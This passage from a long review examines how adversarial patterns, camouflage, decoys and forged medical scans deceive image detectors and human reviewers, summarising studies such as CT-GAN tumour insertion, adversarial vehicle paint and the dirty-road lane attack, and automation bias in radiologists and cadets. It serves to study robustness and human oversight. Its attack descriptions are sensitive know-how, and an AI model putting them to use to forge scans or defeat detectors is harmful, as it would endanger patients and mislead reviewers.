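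This is one official's anecdote, not a published experiment, so it doesn't show how often such tricks work or whether they would defeat a current detector. It illustrates how a detector can fail when people stop looking like its training examples. The Marines needed no gradient or access to the model, but their disguises still count as adversarial examples because they were meant to make the detector fail.

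The story supports Hartnett and colleagues' point that cheap ways to hide things and set up decoys already exist, so a printed patch is only worth using if it works better than they do. In Woo and Lee's digital test, even a random pattern on car roofs cut the detector's mean average precision from 56.2% to 20.0%, and an optimised one cut it to 6.0%.

For a human observer, the box works almost the opposite way from a patch on an aircraft. It hides the Marines, and in a single photograph it might pass for rubbish. But on video, a cardboard box creeping across a field would make almost anyone suspicious.

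## Camouflage and decoys that deceive people as well

Camouflage and dummy weapons, like the Marines' cardboard box, can deceive people as well as detectors, and armies used them against human observers long before neural networks existed. The few studies that showed the same camouflage to people and networks found that both often struggled with the same pictures, though a network sometimes missed a soldier whom people found immediately. Designers now try to deceive both with one pattern, but they have mostly measured whether the pattern looks natural to people, not whether people overlook the vehicle under it.

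### Blending in, imitating and exploiting errors

Camouflage makes an object harder to find or identify. *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), describes two kinds used at sea. Concealment blends a ship into its background, while disruptive camouflage leaves the ship visible but makes its type, size, speed or heading hard to judge. In the First World War, navies used a disruptive camouflage called dazzle paint, covering ships such as HMS Argus in bold, clashing shapes to make an enemy misjudge their course, speed and distance.

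A decoy imitates something the enemy wants to find or destroy, whereas an adversarial pattern exploits a model's errors and need not look like anything to a person.

| Method | Whom it is meant to deceive | How it works | What a person sees if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing camouflage | People, and often sensors | Matches the background | Only the background |
| Disruptive camouflage | People | Breaks up the outline or confuses its shape | Fragments, or a ship on an uncertain course |
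| Decoy | People, machines or both | Imitates a valuable object | A tank, a launcher or a bridge |
| Adversarial pattern | A model | Exploits the model's errors | The real object in strange paint |

Camouflage can hide an object from people, much as a hiding attack hides one from a detector. A decoy makes people see a target that isn't there, which is what a false-target attack does to a detector. A good decoy can deceive both people and detectors because it resembles the real object. If a dummy tank looks like a tank, a detector that reports a tank makes the same mistake a person would. Camouflage and decoys work on any camera and on the naked eye, unlike the digital perturbations that change what people see.

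### Six observers and a detector

Armies usually test camouflage by timing how long people take to find it, which is slow and expensive. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a detector could replace some of those people. The team, mostly from TNO, pasted a picture of a soldier into photographs of Dutch scrubland and of Amsterdam. The suit was either a single colour or an irregular pattern with blotches of many sizes, and its colours came from either the scrubland or the city.

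Six people with no military background, two of them members of the research team, looked at 64 of these pictures four times each. They pressed a key as soon as they found the soldier, which gave a search time. The researchers then measured conspicuity by having participants look far to one side of the soldier and move their gaze closer until they could tell they were seeing a person. The further away their gaze was at that moment, the more conspicuous the soldier.

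The researchers compared both measures with the confidence of YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector. They repeated the test with 14 frames from a film of a real soldier in Dutch woodland camouflage walking through a forest.

| Correlation between | 64 edited pictures | 14 film frames |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence and people's search time | −0.65 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| Detector's confidence and conspicuity | 0.76 | 0.58 |
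| People's search time and conspicuity | −0.84 | −0.05 (not significant) |

In the edited pictures, people took longer to find the soldiers to which the detector gave lower confidence scores. The detector predicted how conspicuous the soldiers were almost as well as people's search times did. The film results are much less certain because they come from only 14 frames. The measured correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.85.

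Part of the agreement probably comes from distance, because the soldier looked smaller in the more distant positions and small figures are harder to find whatever they wear. The effect of colour is better evidence about camouflage, because every suit appeared in the same positions. In the scrubland, people took an average of 883 milliseconds to find a soldier in scrubland colours and 671 to find one in city colours. In the city, they took 935 milliseconds when the colours matched and 860 when they didn't. The detector's average confidence was also lower when the colours matched (0.63) than when they didn't (0.77).

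Every picture contained exactly one soldier, so the test could not measure how often people or the detector would report a soldier who wasn't there. The researchers also counted detections with a confidence as low as 0.0001, which a working system would discard. The detector's confidence ranged from 0.26 to 0.97 across the film's 14 frames, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would have missed the soldier in at least one. People's average time to find him was between 500 and 750 milliseconds in every frame.

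The team posted a preprint of the paper in 2024 with the same main conclusion. The two versions differ in one detail of a preliminary test, which used a grey suit and no human observers. In the preprint, the detector reached 80% confidence only once the soldier was about 60 pixels tall in the city and 40 in the scrubland. The published paper swaps these figures but still concludes that the suit worked better in the city, so the figures can't be used to tell which place is easier to hide in.

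### Broken outlines

People and the detector differed most clearly on the blotchy suit in scrubland colours. The detector had trouble with this suit in both places, and more trouble when the soldier was close than when he was far away. In the city, people found the city colours harder to spot. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the dark, high-contrast blotches hid the soldier's arms and other body parts from the detector, which seems to need most of a body to recognise a person, while people can do so from a smaller part. The detector also missed the real soldier when he squatted.

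*Testing the equivalency of human "predators" and deep neural networks* (Arias, Behrendt and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and six types of network found artificial moths on tree trunks. The moths' wings had transparent areas that showed the bark behind them. According to the abstract published with the data, people and four of the six networks had more trouble finding the moths when these areas were larger. When the transparent areas touched one side of the moth's outline, only people and one network, GoogLeNet, found the moth harder to detect.

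As the moth got further away, transparent areas that broke its outline became more effective against people and less effective against networks. This fits the TNO result, where the blotchy suit lost its advantage over the plain one as the soldier appeared smaller. Breaking up an outline may work best on networks at close range and on people at long range, but the evidence comes from one detector and six classifiers, all old, and from two very different kinds of target.

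Broken outlines can deceive people too. *Disruptive camouflage tricks the human eye*, an FFI field study, had observers search 12 natural scenes for human targets. Five of the scenes tested coloured patches along the outline of the target's head, and the study found that such patches can significantly lengthen the time people need. The patches may be easy to see, but they stop the head from looking like a head. They were designed without a gradient or a model, and they exploit the way people use outlines. Armies have taught this kind of camouflage for decades.

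Another FFI trial, *Discriminating between camouflaged targets by their time of detection*, tested only people. It recorded how long 148 observers took to find six kinds of camouflaged mannequin in 12 scenes. Testing a network on FFI's pictures would give a much firmer comparison between people and networks than TNO's study, which had only six observers.

### Asking a model how hidden something is

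Newer detectors may predict people's judgments better. Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues (2026), in *SeamCam*, scored the camouflage of animals by how well software could recover their outlines. A detector that knows the species proposes up to seven places where the animal might be, and a second model traces the outline of whatever is there. The score is

$$\zeta = 1-\max_{S}\frac{|M_S\cap M^*|}{|M_S\cup M^*|}$$

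Here *M*\* is the animal's true area and *M*ₛ is the area covered by a chosen set *S* of the proposals. The fraction is their overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Seven proposals give 127 possible sets, and the method keeps the one that fits best. A score of 0 means the software recovered the animal perfectly, and 1 means it found none of it.

In 2,390 comparisons, 94 people judged which of two animals was better camouflaged. The camouflage score matched their judgments 78.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This figure is not a detector's success rate, because the method chooses among the detector's predictions using the animal's true outline, which wouldn't be available in the field.

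The study also gives a reason to distrust simple colour-matching formulas like those some patch designers used. An older score, CamOT, compares an object's appearance with its background. It rated a plainly visible polar bear as well hidden because the bear's colour and lighting resembled its surroundings.

### Frigates painted for a classifier

FFI has also worked on patterns that target machines. Løkken and colleagues trained a network to add patterns to photographs of frigates so that a second network, a ship classifier, would misclassify the frigates as civilian vessels. The patterns covered only part of each ship and let a little of the original surface show through to imitate paint.

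These patterns misled the classifiers more than an obvious disguise did. When the researchers pasted pieces of cruise ships or a chequerboard onto the same areas, every classifier still confidently called the frigates military. One classifier had learned only to tell frigates from cruise ships, and a striped pattern made to fool it succeeded on five of six test photographs.

The pattern worked poorly on other classifiers. It fooled a deeper classifier trained on the same photographs once in six attempts, and it had no effect on three classifiers trained on 93,000 photographs of many kinds of ship. The researchers then designed a single pattern to make four classifiers less certain. Each of the four misclassified at least two of the six frigates as civilian ships, but the researchers tested this pattern only on the classifiers they had used to make it.

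Løkken and colleagues compare their patterns to dazzle paint, since both leave a ship visible but are meant to make the observer misjudge it. Someone who knows ships would probably still recognise a striped frigate by its hull and mast in a sharp photograph. At long range the stripes might confuse people too, but the study can't show whether they do, because it used only six digital photographs and did not test the patterns on people.

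### Patterns meant for people and machines together

In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried to paint vehicles in a driving simulator so that the paint would deceive detectors but look natural to people. Their method, UYE, first paints the vehicle in the colours of its surroundings. It then adjusts the paint to draw a vision model's attention away from the vehicle, while penalising changes that make the paint look less natural.

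To measure naturalness, the researchers had 20 volunteers and GPT-4o score the same pictures of vehicles with seven kinds of camouflage. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o's average scores for the seven methods correlated at 0.60 with the volunteers' scores. The correlation rose to 0.93 when the researchers added step-by-step instructions and examples. They then used GPT-4o to score 5,000 pictures and trained a smaller network on the results. UYE adjusted its paint to raise the naturalness score from this network.

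People's judgment therefore influenced the design only through two models. The correlation of 0.93 is also based on only seven averages, so it shows that GPT-4o ranked the methods much as people did, but not that it can judge a single picture reliably.

The table shows how much less effective camouflage is against detectors when it looks natural. The middle columns give each detector's average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values mean the camouflage works better. The last column gives GPT-4o's score for how natural the camouflage looks, where higher is more natural.

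| Paint | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | GroundingDINO | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicle | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.606 | 5.2 |
| Colours of the surroundings only | 0.452 | 0.540 | 0.341 | 5.6 |
| Attack without the naturalness penalties | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.040 | 3.8 |
| UYE | 0.218 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 5.9 |

The attack cut Co-DETR's average precision by 79% without the penalties and by 54% with them. For YOLOv8, the cuts were 78% and 61%. UYE still did far more damage than background colours alone, so the adversarial adjustment caused most of the damage to these detectors.

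In a final test, volunteers gave UYE an average of 6.0 for naturalness. The best competing method scored 6.1, and the best of the four designed purely to attack detectors scored 4.8. These results support the claim that UYE looks more natural than most adversarial paint, but not the word "unnoticed" in the paper's title, because the study doesn't report search times or how many vehicles people missed. GPT-4o also rated UYE's vehicle as more natural than an ordinary one, which suggests that its score depends partly on how closely the vehicle resembles the background.

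The effect was even weaker in a physical test, in which Xie and colleagues stuck printed patterns onto a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt. YOLOv8 detected the truck better with UYE's pattern than without any pattern, scoring 0.838 compared with 0.739. GroundingDINO's score fell only from 0.922 to 0.802.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, have a similar aim and a similar problem of definition in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They used an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs. One version copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings, which would be impractical for a moving vehicle because it would need constant repainting. Another copies a feature common in that type of scene, such as blue sky for an aircraft. The researchers report that the detectors'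 average precision fell by more than 38% and that the results looked stealthier to people than earlier designs. But they define stealthiness as realism and the absence of patterns that attract attention, so a car with realistic paint can count as stealthy even when it is in full view.

Some designers start from patterns that already hide things from people. *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage patterns for counter-AI reconnaissance* (Hübner and Schwegmann, 2024) proposes two ways to make camouflage confuse several networks without making it less effective against human observers. Others judge camouflage by a detector's score. In *VSAI* (Gulrez, Culpepper and colleagues, 2024), YOLOv8's mean average precision on street scenes with the generated patterns was 7.2%, but this does not show how well a person would do on the same scenes.

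Schwegmann, a camouflage researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for optronics, expects adversarial patterns to supplement ordinary camouflage, not replace it. In Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, he calls their effects "sometimes quite fragile in the real world" because they depend on geometry, distance and the type of sensor. Saab sells camouflage and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but his judgment agrees with the outdoor patch trials. Schwegmann also warns that uniform camouflage makes classification easier for a model. A network could learn to recognise the regular repeats in a printed net's pattern even if a person never noticed them.

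### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

Decoys have been used to deceive people for longer than any of these patterns. During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo put out dummy tanks, guns and bridges to fool aircrews, who mostly flew too high to see them well. *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, a May 2000 Newsweek article by John Barry and Evan Thomas, described several of these decoys, based on a US Air Force investigation. The guns were black logs on old truck wheels. One bridge was plastic sheeting stretched across a river about 300 yards from the real one, and NATO aircraft "destroyed" it many times.

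It is much less clear how many of the weapons NATO counted as destroyed were decoys. At the end of the campaign, the Pentagon estimated that NATO had hit about 120 tanks. In September 1999 General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, reported 93 confirmed hits after investigators had visited the sites. Newsweek reported that the investigators had found only 14 destroyed tanks, but the Pentagon stood by the higher figure. The gap doesn't measure how well the decoys worked, because Yugoslav troops could remove damaged tanks, pilots could report the same tank twice, and a hit does not always destroy a tank. The descriptions of the dummies are better evidence that aircrews attacked some of them.

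In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine was using wooden copies of HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drone operators mistook the copies for real launchers and passed on their positions, and ships in the Black Sea fired at them. A senior Ukrainian official told the newspaper that the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks.

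The newspaper had seen photographs of the copies, so there is good evidence that they existed. The figure of ten missiles comes from one side in the war. A US diplomat said Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS launchers than the United States had sent. Decoys could explain that claim, but so could exaggeration.

Neither case required an error that only neural networks make. A log on wheels looks like a gun from three miles up because the details that distinguish them are too small to see. A detector trained on good photographs of guns might make the same mistake, or it might miss the dummy because the dummy doesn't look enough like the guns in those photographs. Nobody appears to have published a test of people and detectors on the same military decoys.

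### Heat, tracks, movement and context

People often recognize a decoy from information that a single photograph lacks. A thermal camera can show whether an engine has been running, and wood or fabric warms and cools differently from steel. Radar can distinguish a metal vehicle from an inflatable one. Saab notes that camouflage that works in visible light may still stand out to thermal or radar sensors, and the same is true of a cheap dummy.

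A tank weighs tens of tonnes and leaves ruts in soft ground, but soldiers can carry an inflatable decoy into place without leaving ruts. A real launcher also moves after it fires, and its crew needs fuel and ammunition. An analyst who compares pictures from several days may notice that a decoy never moves and that nobody visits it.

Van der Burg and colleagues point out that even a soldier in ideal camouflage becomes conspicuous as soon as he moves. Their detector treated each film frame as a separate picture, so it couldn't use movement as a cue, though other detection systems can.

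A careful enemy will fake these cues too. According to the National WWII Museum, the Ghost Army, a US Army unit, deceived German forces in 1944 and 1945. The unit set up inflatable tanks, used bulldozers to make tank tracks around them, played recordings of armoured columns through loudspeakers and sent false radio messages. An observer who checked the tanks against the tracks, the noise or the radio traffic would have found them consistent. An enemy can likewise put a heater inside a dummy or move the dummy at night.

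These cues can also mislead an observer about real weapons. A tank that has stood under a net for a week is cold, and rain may have washed away its tracks. An analyst who has learned to dismiss cold, motionless vehicles as dummies could dismiss this tank too.

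## Experts and operators checking manipulated material

Most of the volunteers described so far had no training in the task and no machine's answer to help or mislead them, while radiologists and image analysts often have both. The closest tests of such people come from medicine. Radiologists who didn't know that someone had altered the scans accepted nearly all of the changes, and they still missed many after a warning. In other experiments, experts followed a machine's wrong answers about unaltered images.

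### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images, to add or hide signs of lung cancer. Their software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle and has an image generator fill the gap with a tumour or healthy tissue. It then adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. The software misleads a diagnostic model by changing what the scan shows, so it should mislead a doctor too. It doesn't use the gradient of any diagnostic model.

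Three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience diagnosed 80 scans and spent about ten minutes on each. They didn't know that 60 of the scans had been altered. In the table, a diagnosis is wrong if it didn't match the patient's real condition.

| Scans | Diagnoses by the three radiologists | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unaltered | 30 | 0 |
| Cancer, unaltered | 30 | 1 |
| Tumour added | 90 | 89 |
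| Tumours removed | 90 | 81 |

With only one mistake in 60 diagnoses of unaltered scans, lack of skill can't explain the other results. The radiologists judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. One of them mentioned some noise at the site of a removed tumour, but nobody reported anything else unusual. A prize-winning screening model did no better and misread at least 56 of the 60 altered scans. (The paper's summary says that radiologists missed 94% of the removals, but the counts in its results table come to 90%.)

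The same radiologists then learned about the attack and looked for signs of it in 20 more scans, half of them altered. They still got 9 of 15 diagnoses (60%) wrong for patients with added tumours and 13 of 15 (87%) wrong for those with removed ones. The warning clearly helped with added tumours, but there were only five scans of each kind. One radiologist had also noticed a pattern that revealed several of the fakes, and another attacker's software might not produce that pattern.

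Removals were much harder to find. The radiologists recognised 2 of the 30 removals they judged, and also reported 5 removals where nothing had been removed. Unlike an added tumour, a removed one gives a doctor nothing obvious to inspect, because what remains looks like ordinary tissue. A reviewer faces the same difficulty when an attack hides an object from a detector.

A warned expert can be very good at spotting crude forgeries. In a further test, one of the radiologists looked at 20 scans. In ten of them, a simple program had added a tumour copied from another patient. The radiologist caught all ten but also called three of the ten real scans fake. The copied tumours cut across airways and had the wrong noise around them.

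Newer image generators may leave fewer such clues. *CT-GAN* is named after generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognised nearly all the pictures from a generator of this kind as artificial, but they mistook more than three-quarters of those from a newer kind, a diffusion model, for real or merely edited pictures.

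### Breast radiologists and altered mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of experts on altered scans that also fooled a model. (This is a different Zhou from the one who tested whether people can guess a machine's mistakes.) The team used image generators to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from others. Of 363 images that a diagnostic model had classified correctly, the model misclassified 251 (69%) after the change.

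Five breast radiologists then labelled images "real", "not real" or "unsure". In the main session, half of the 436 images were fake. Nobody told the radiologists the proportion, but they could tell from the question that some images might not be genuine. After that session, they studied 100 real images next to their altered versions, with the differences shown, and then judged 440 new images.

In the table, "doubted" means that the radiologist called a real image fake or was unsure about it.

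| Radiologist's experience | Fakes caught, before training | Real images doubted, before training | Fakes caught, after training | Real images doubted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training showed promise, but only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years' experience caught more fakes after training, mainly by becoming more likely to call any image fake. That radiologist's *d′*, which combines hits and false alarms, was about 0.4 both before and after. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting fakes. The study tested five people after one short, unguided lesson, so it can't show what better training might achieve.

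More time didn't obviously help either. Before training, the radiologists averaged between 7 and 19 seconds per image, and the two slowest were the least accurate. Those two may have been slow because they found the task hard.

The radiologists didn't diagnose anyone and never saw the model's answer, so the study measures how well experts notice tampering, but not how often it would lead them to the wrong treatment. They also saw single images at reduced resolution, whereas a doctor in a hospital can compare a scan with the patient's notes and earlier scans. Zhou and colleagues expect such comparisons to reveal when an attacker has replaced a scan with a completely different one, but they consider a small change to the right patient's scan much harder to catch.

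Medical knowledge may be of little help in telling whether an image is genuine. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that radiologists can't easily distinguish AI-generated X-rays from real ones. The study behind the release tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 images, half of them synthetic (Iversen, 2026, *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds*). A doctor can interpret a synthetic X-ray correctly without realising it is fake. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and synthetic images, and more experienced radiologists were no better at spotting fakes.

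### A wrong answer next to an unaltered image

A perturbation too faint to change what a doctor sees can still change a model's diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues suggest that experts would easily catch such an attack because the model's answer wouldn't match the image. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own evidence, gives reason to doubt that they would.

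The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Next to each mammogram, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the experimenters had made up. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
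|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These mammograms were unaltered, so wrong suggestions alone could make experts misjudge them. The difference between the table's two columns is somewhat larger than the effect of wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists. Without any suggestion, their accuracy would probably have been between the two columns.

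Rating a mammogram takes fine judgment, and people should be harder to sway when the evidence is plain. A wrong label is unlikely to make anyone see a gibbon in a photograph of a panda, but it could have much more influence on how someone reads a blurred image of a vehicle under a net.

Some people follow an AI's wrong answer even after reading the image correctly themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees rated mammograms and recommended next steps while seeing an AI risk estimate. When the estimate was wrong, trainees who had rated the mammogram correctly still changed their recommendation to follow it in 19.4% of cases. A reviewer could similarly recognise a civilian truck but still act on the model's incorrect "rocket launcher" label.

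Warning people that a machine is unreliable doesn't always stop them from following its wrong advice. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed such advice despite a warning. Five radiology societies acknowledge in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption that people and machines will catch each other's errors.

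No attacker chose the errors in these experiments. An attacker could leave a model alone until its users trust it, then attack only the images that matter. Dratsch and colleagues similarly began with ten correct ratings. An attack that works from many angles could also make a wrong answer more convincing, because the model would give the same answer from each angle. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), people could direct a classifier's attention to different parts of a picture before accepting or rejecting its label. When the classifier was wrong and kept giving the same answer, their decisions were right only 52.55% of the time, barely better than chance.

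### Losing trust in a model that is right

An attacker can also gain by making people distrust a good model. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this with real adversarial perturbations. In the study, 225 online workers sorted photographs of birds into nine types, with help from a model that was 96% accurate on clean photographs. For each photograph, the worker gave an answer, saw the model's answer and then gave a final one.

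The researchers attacked the model on 5 of the first 16 photographs. For some workers they chose the 5 at random, and for others they chose photographs that people were likely to feel sure about. They did not attack the last 10 photographs, and the model got all of them right. Workers agreed with the model less often on these 10 if the earlier attacks had targeted photographs that people were likely to feel sure about (*p* = 0.031).

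The difference was small, with the choice of photographs explaining about 2% of the variation in how often workers agreed with the model. When the model disagreed with a worker's first answer, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they switched. The experiment compared two ways of attacking and had no group without attacks, so it can't show how much trust people lost overall. Lu and colleagues measured reliance only on the last ten photographs, so we don't know how often workers corrected the model while it was under attack.

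Losing trust is a sensible reaction to obvious mistakes, and it protects people if the attacks continue. It harms them if the attacks stop and they keep ignoring correct answers. An attacker who wants people to ignore a detector may therefore prefer to cause errors they will notice.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

In the experiment closest to military review, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, which were partly obscured. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 university-educated young people who had taken the same test in 2022.

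In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong advice from the AI in an estimated 8.3% of their answers, compared with 18.2% in the other group. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, though they can't prove it.

Both percentages may understate how persuasive the advice was. The analysis has about as many trials as it would if it included every easier round with AI advice. If it did, some participants would have made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice, and so had no reason to switch. The finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials has the same problem, since many of these participants may already have been right.

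The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that their adviser, an AI or an analyst, had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is reasonable if errors are random. But testing on ordinary images gives little indication of how a model will perform under attack, so a good test record could lead people to trust the model during an attack.

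The experiment also covered only one of the two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. Participants could wrongly act on bad advice, but the test could not measure whether they would overlook something because the machine had raised no alarm, which is the error a hiding attack is meant to cause.

### Drivers and a dirty patch of road

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) is one of the few studies to ask people about a physical attack in the kind of scene where they would encounter it. The attack uses a sheet on the road with grey marks that look like dirt but mislead lane-keeping software. In computer tests on recordings of real drives, the car reached the lane line in under a second on average.

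The researchers showed 100 people with driving experience a series of still pictures from the driver's seat, the last from one second before the car would reach the line. At each picture they asked whether the person would take over the steering, without mentioning an attack. Even with the most visible marks, fewer than 25% said they would take over by the last picture, just before the steering started to go wrong. At 2.5 seconds away, which is about a driver's reaction time according to official guidance, fewer than 20% said they would. The two fainter patterns caused no more concern at that point than a plain patch without marks.

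These drivers could see the strongest pattern clearly, but most didn't treat it as a danger to the car's software. This supports the earlier point that a visible patch need not arouse suspicion. However, they were answering a questionnaire rather than driving, and the researchers excluded anyone who would have taken over on a normal road. A driver on the road would also feel the car swerve, though probably too late to stop it crossing the line.

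### Seconds and milliseconds

People in all of these jobs have far longer to look than participants in the experiments on short viewing.

| Task | Time to look or decide |
|---|---|
| Animals and vegetables, Elsayed and colleagues | 63 milliseconds, then masks |
| Animals, Gaziv and colleagues | 200 milliseconds, with unlimited time to answer |
| Driver reacting to a hazard | 2.5 to 3 seconds |
| Cadet identifying an aircraft | 7 or 10 seconds |
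| Radiologist judging whether a mammogram is real | 7 to 19 seconds on average, at their own pace |
| Radiologist diagnosing a CT scan | About 10 minutes, at their own pace |

Experiments on time-limited viewing don't show that a pilot, driver or analyst with several seconds to decide is more vulnerable to perturbations. The 63-millisecond exposure was meant to limit feedback in the brain and left no time for a second glance. Seven seconds is over 100 times as long and allows perhaps 20 eye movements.

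They don't rule it out either, because an analyst can have much longer for an image than for each object in it. An analyst with ten seconds for an aerial photograph of 100 vehicles averages a tenth of a second per vehicle. Unlike the participants in the laboratory, the analyst can look back at anything odd, and no mask interrupts the first glance. Nobody appears to have tested whether perturbations have more effect in such a hurried search.

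Time pressure may affect reviewers more by leading them to accept an AI's false label than by making them misperceive the image. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, cite research that people tend to follow an AI when a deadline is tight, whereas more time lets them check its suggestions. More time doesn't always help, though, since the radiologists had ten minutes per scan and were still fooled by the altered tumours.

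### Experiments nobody has run

There is little research on people who work with a model under attack. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors. Their count is probably too low, because it includes no paper on human perception from 2023, the year of the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues and by Gaziv and colleagues. But even several times as many papers would be a tiny share of the list.

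No published experiment appears to have tested trained military reviewers on physical patches in real sensor feeds. The cadets judged unpatched aircraft, and the outdoor trials tested patches only on detectors. Research on drone operators doesn't test this either. For example, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) is about operators' reliance on software that warns of intrusions into a drone's systems, not about altered imagery.

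The medical studies can't easily replace such a test. A forged tumour is meant to look real to a doctor, while most patches leave the aircraft clearly visible. A radiologist also examines one patient at a time, whereas a military analyst may search a large area for something that might not be there.

Researchers could extend the test of image analysts suggested earlier by using real drone footage and varying the detector's answer separately from the image. Analysts would see each view with a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. Comparing their results on patched and unpatched vehicles without any answer would show how the patch itself affects people. Adding the wrong answer would show how much more damage the misled detector does. Researchers would also need to include vehicles that the detector missed, warn only some analysts about attacks, and keep attacks rare enough that nobody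 expects one in every image.

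## The argument for a human check against deception

A common reason for having a person check a model's output is that an enemy who fools the model will probably not fool the person as well. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The enemy's alteration misleads the model.
2. The same alteration does not mislead a person.
3. The reviewer sees the evidence itself, not just the model's conclusion.
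4. The reviewer has the time and a reason to look at it.
5. The reviewer's judgement prevails over the model's.
6. The enemy cannot cheaply deceive the person and the model together.

If the alteration doesn't mislead the model, the reviewer has nothing to correct. If any of the other premises is false, the deception may succeed despite the review.

### How well each premise holds

Attacks mislead models most reliably when the attacker can change the digital image. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of US military uses of AI, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested how much the attacker needs to know about the model. They trained a small classifier that got 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures right. An attacker with an exact copy of the classifier reduced its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither its training pictures nor its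 design still reduced it to 18%, but this attacker's own training pictures came from the same collection, which probably made the task too easy.

Attackers do much worse when they have to change the physical scene instead of the digital image. The RAND study describes a desert test with a Jeep and a drone, apparently the same one in which Hartnett and colleagues called printed patches "entirely ineffective". It reports that printed patches did disrupt the detectors, but only up to an altitude of about 100 feet, whereas digital patches had reduced detection to nearly zero. Even below 100 feet, the examples show a detector reporting the Jeep as two objects, which would still have led a reviewer to it.

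Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a patch worked on 99% of frames in a 30-frame-a-second video, the detector would find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They probably aren't, because successive frames look almost the same, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

The second premise holds for most of the attacks that fool ordinary networks. People name the panda correctly and can see an aircraft with a patch on its wing. Van Lier and colleagues suspect that trained operators would notice their faint pattern on military video, because it adds fine detail that the camera's optics would normally blur, but they didn't test this. The premise fails for forged tumours, good decoys and some perturbations made with robust models. A defender can therefore rely on it only if they know which method the enemy will use.

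A reviewer can see the evidence most easily after a false-target attack, because every false report points to an image that the reviewer can open. But the image may be hard to interpret. Synthetic aperture radar builds pictures from radar echoes, and reading them takes highly trained analysts. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a layperson could tell the vehicles in such pictures apart. If an attacker has altered the image digitally, the reviewer sees the altered version and has no independent view of the scene.

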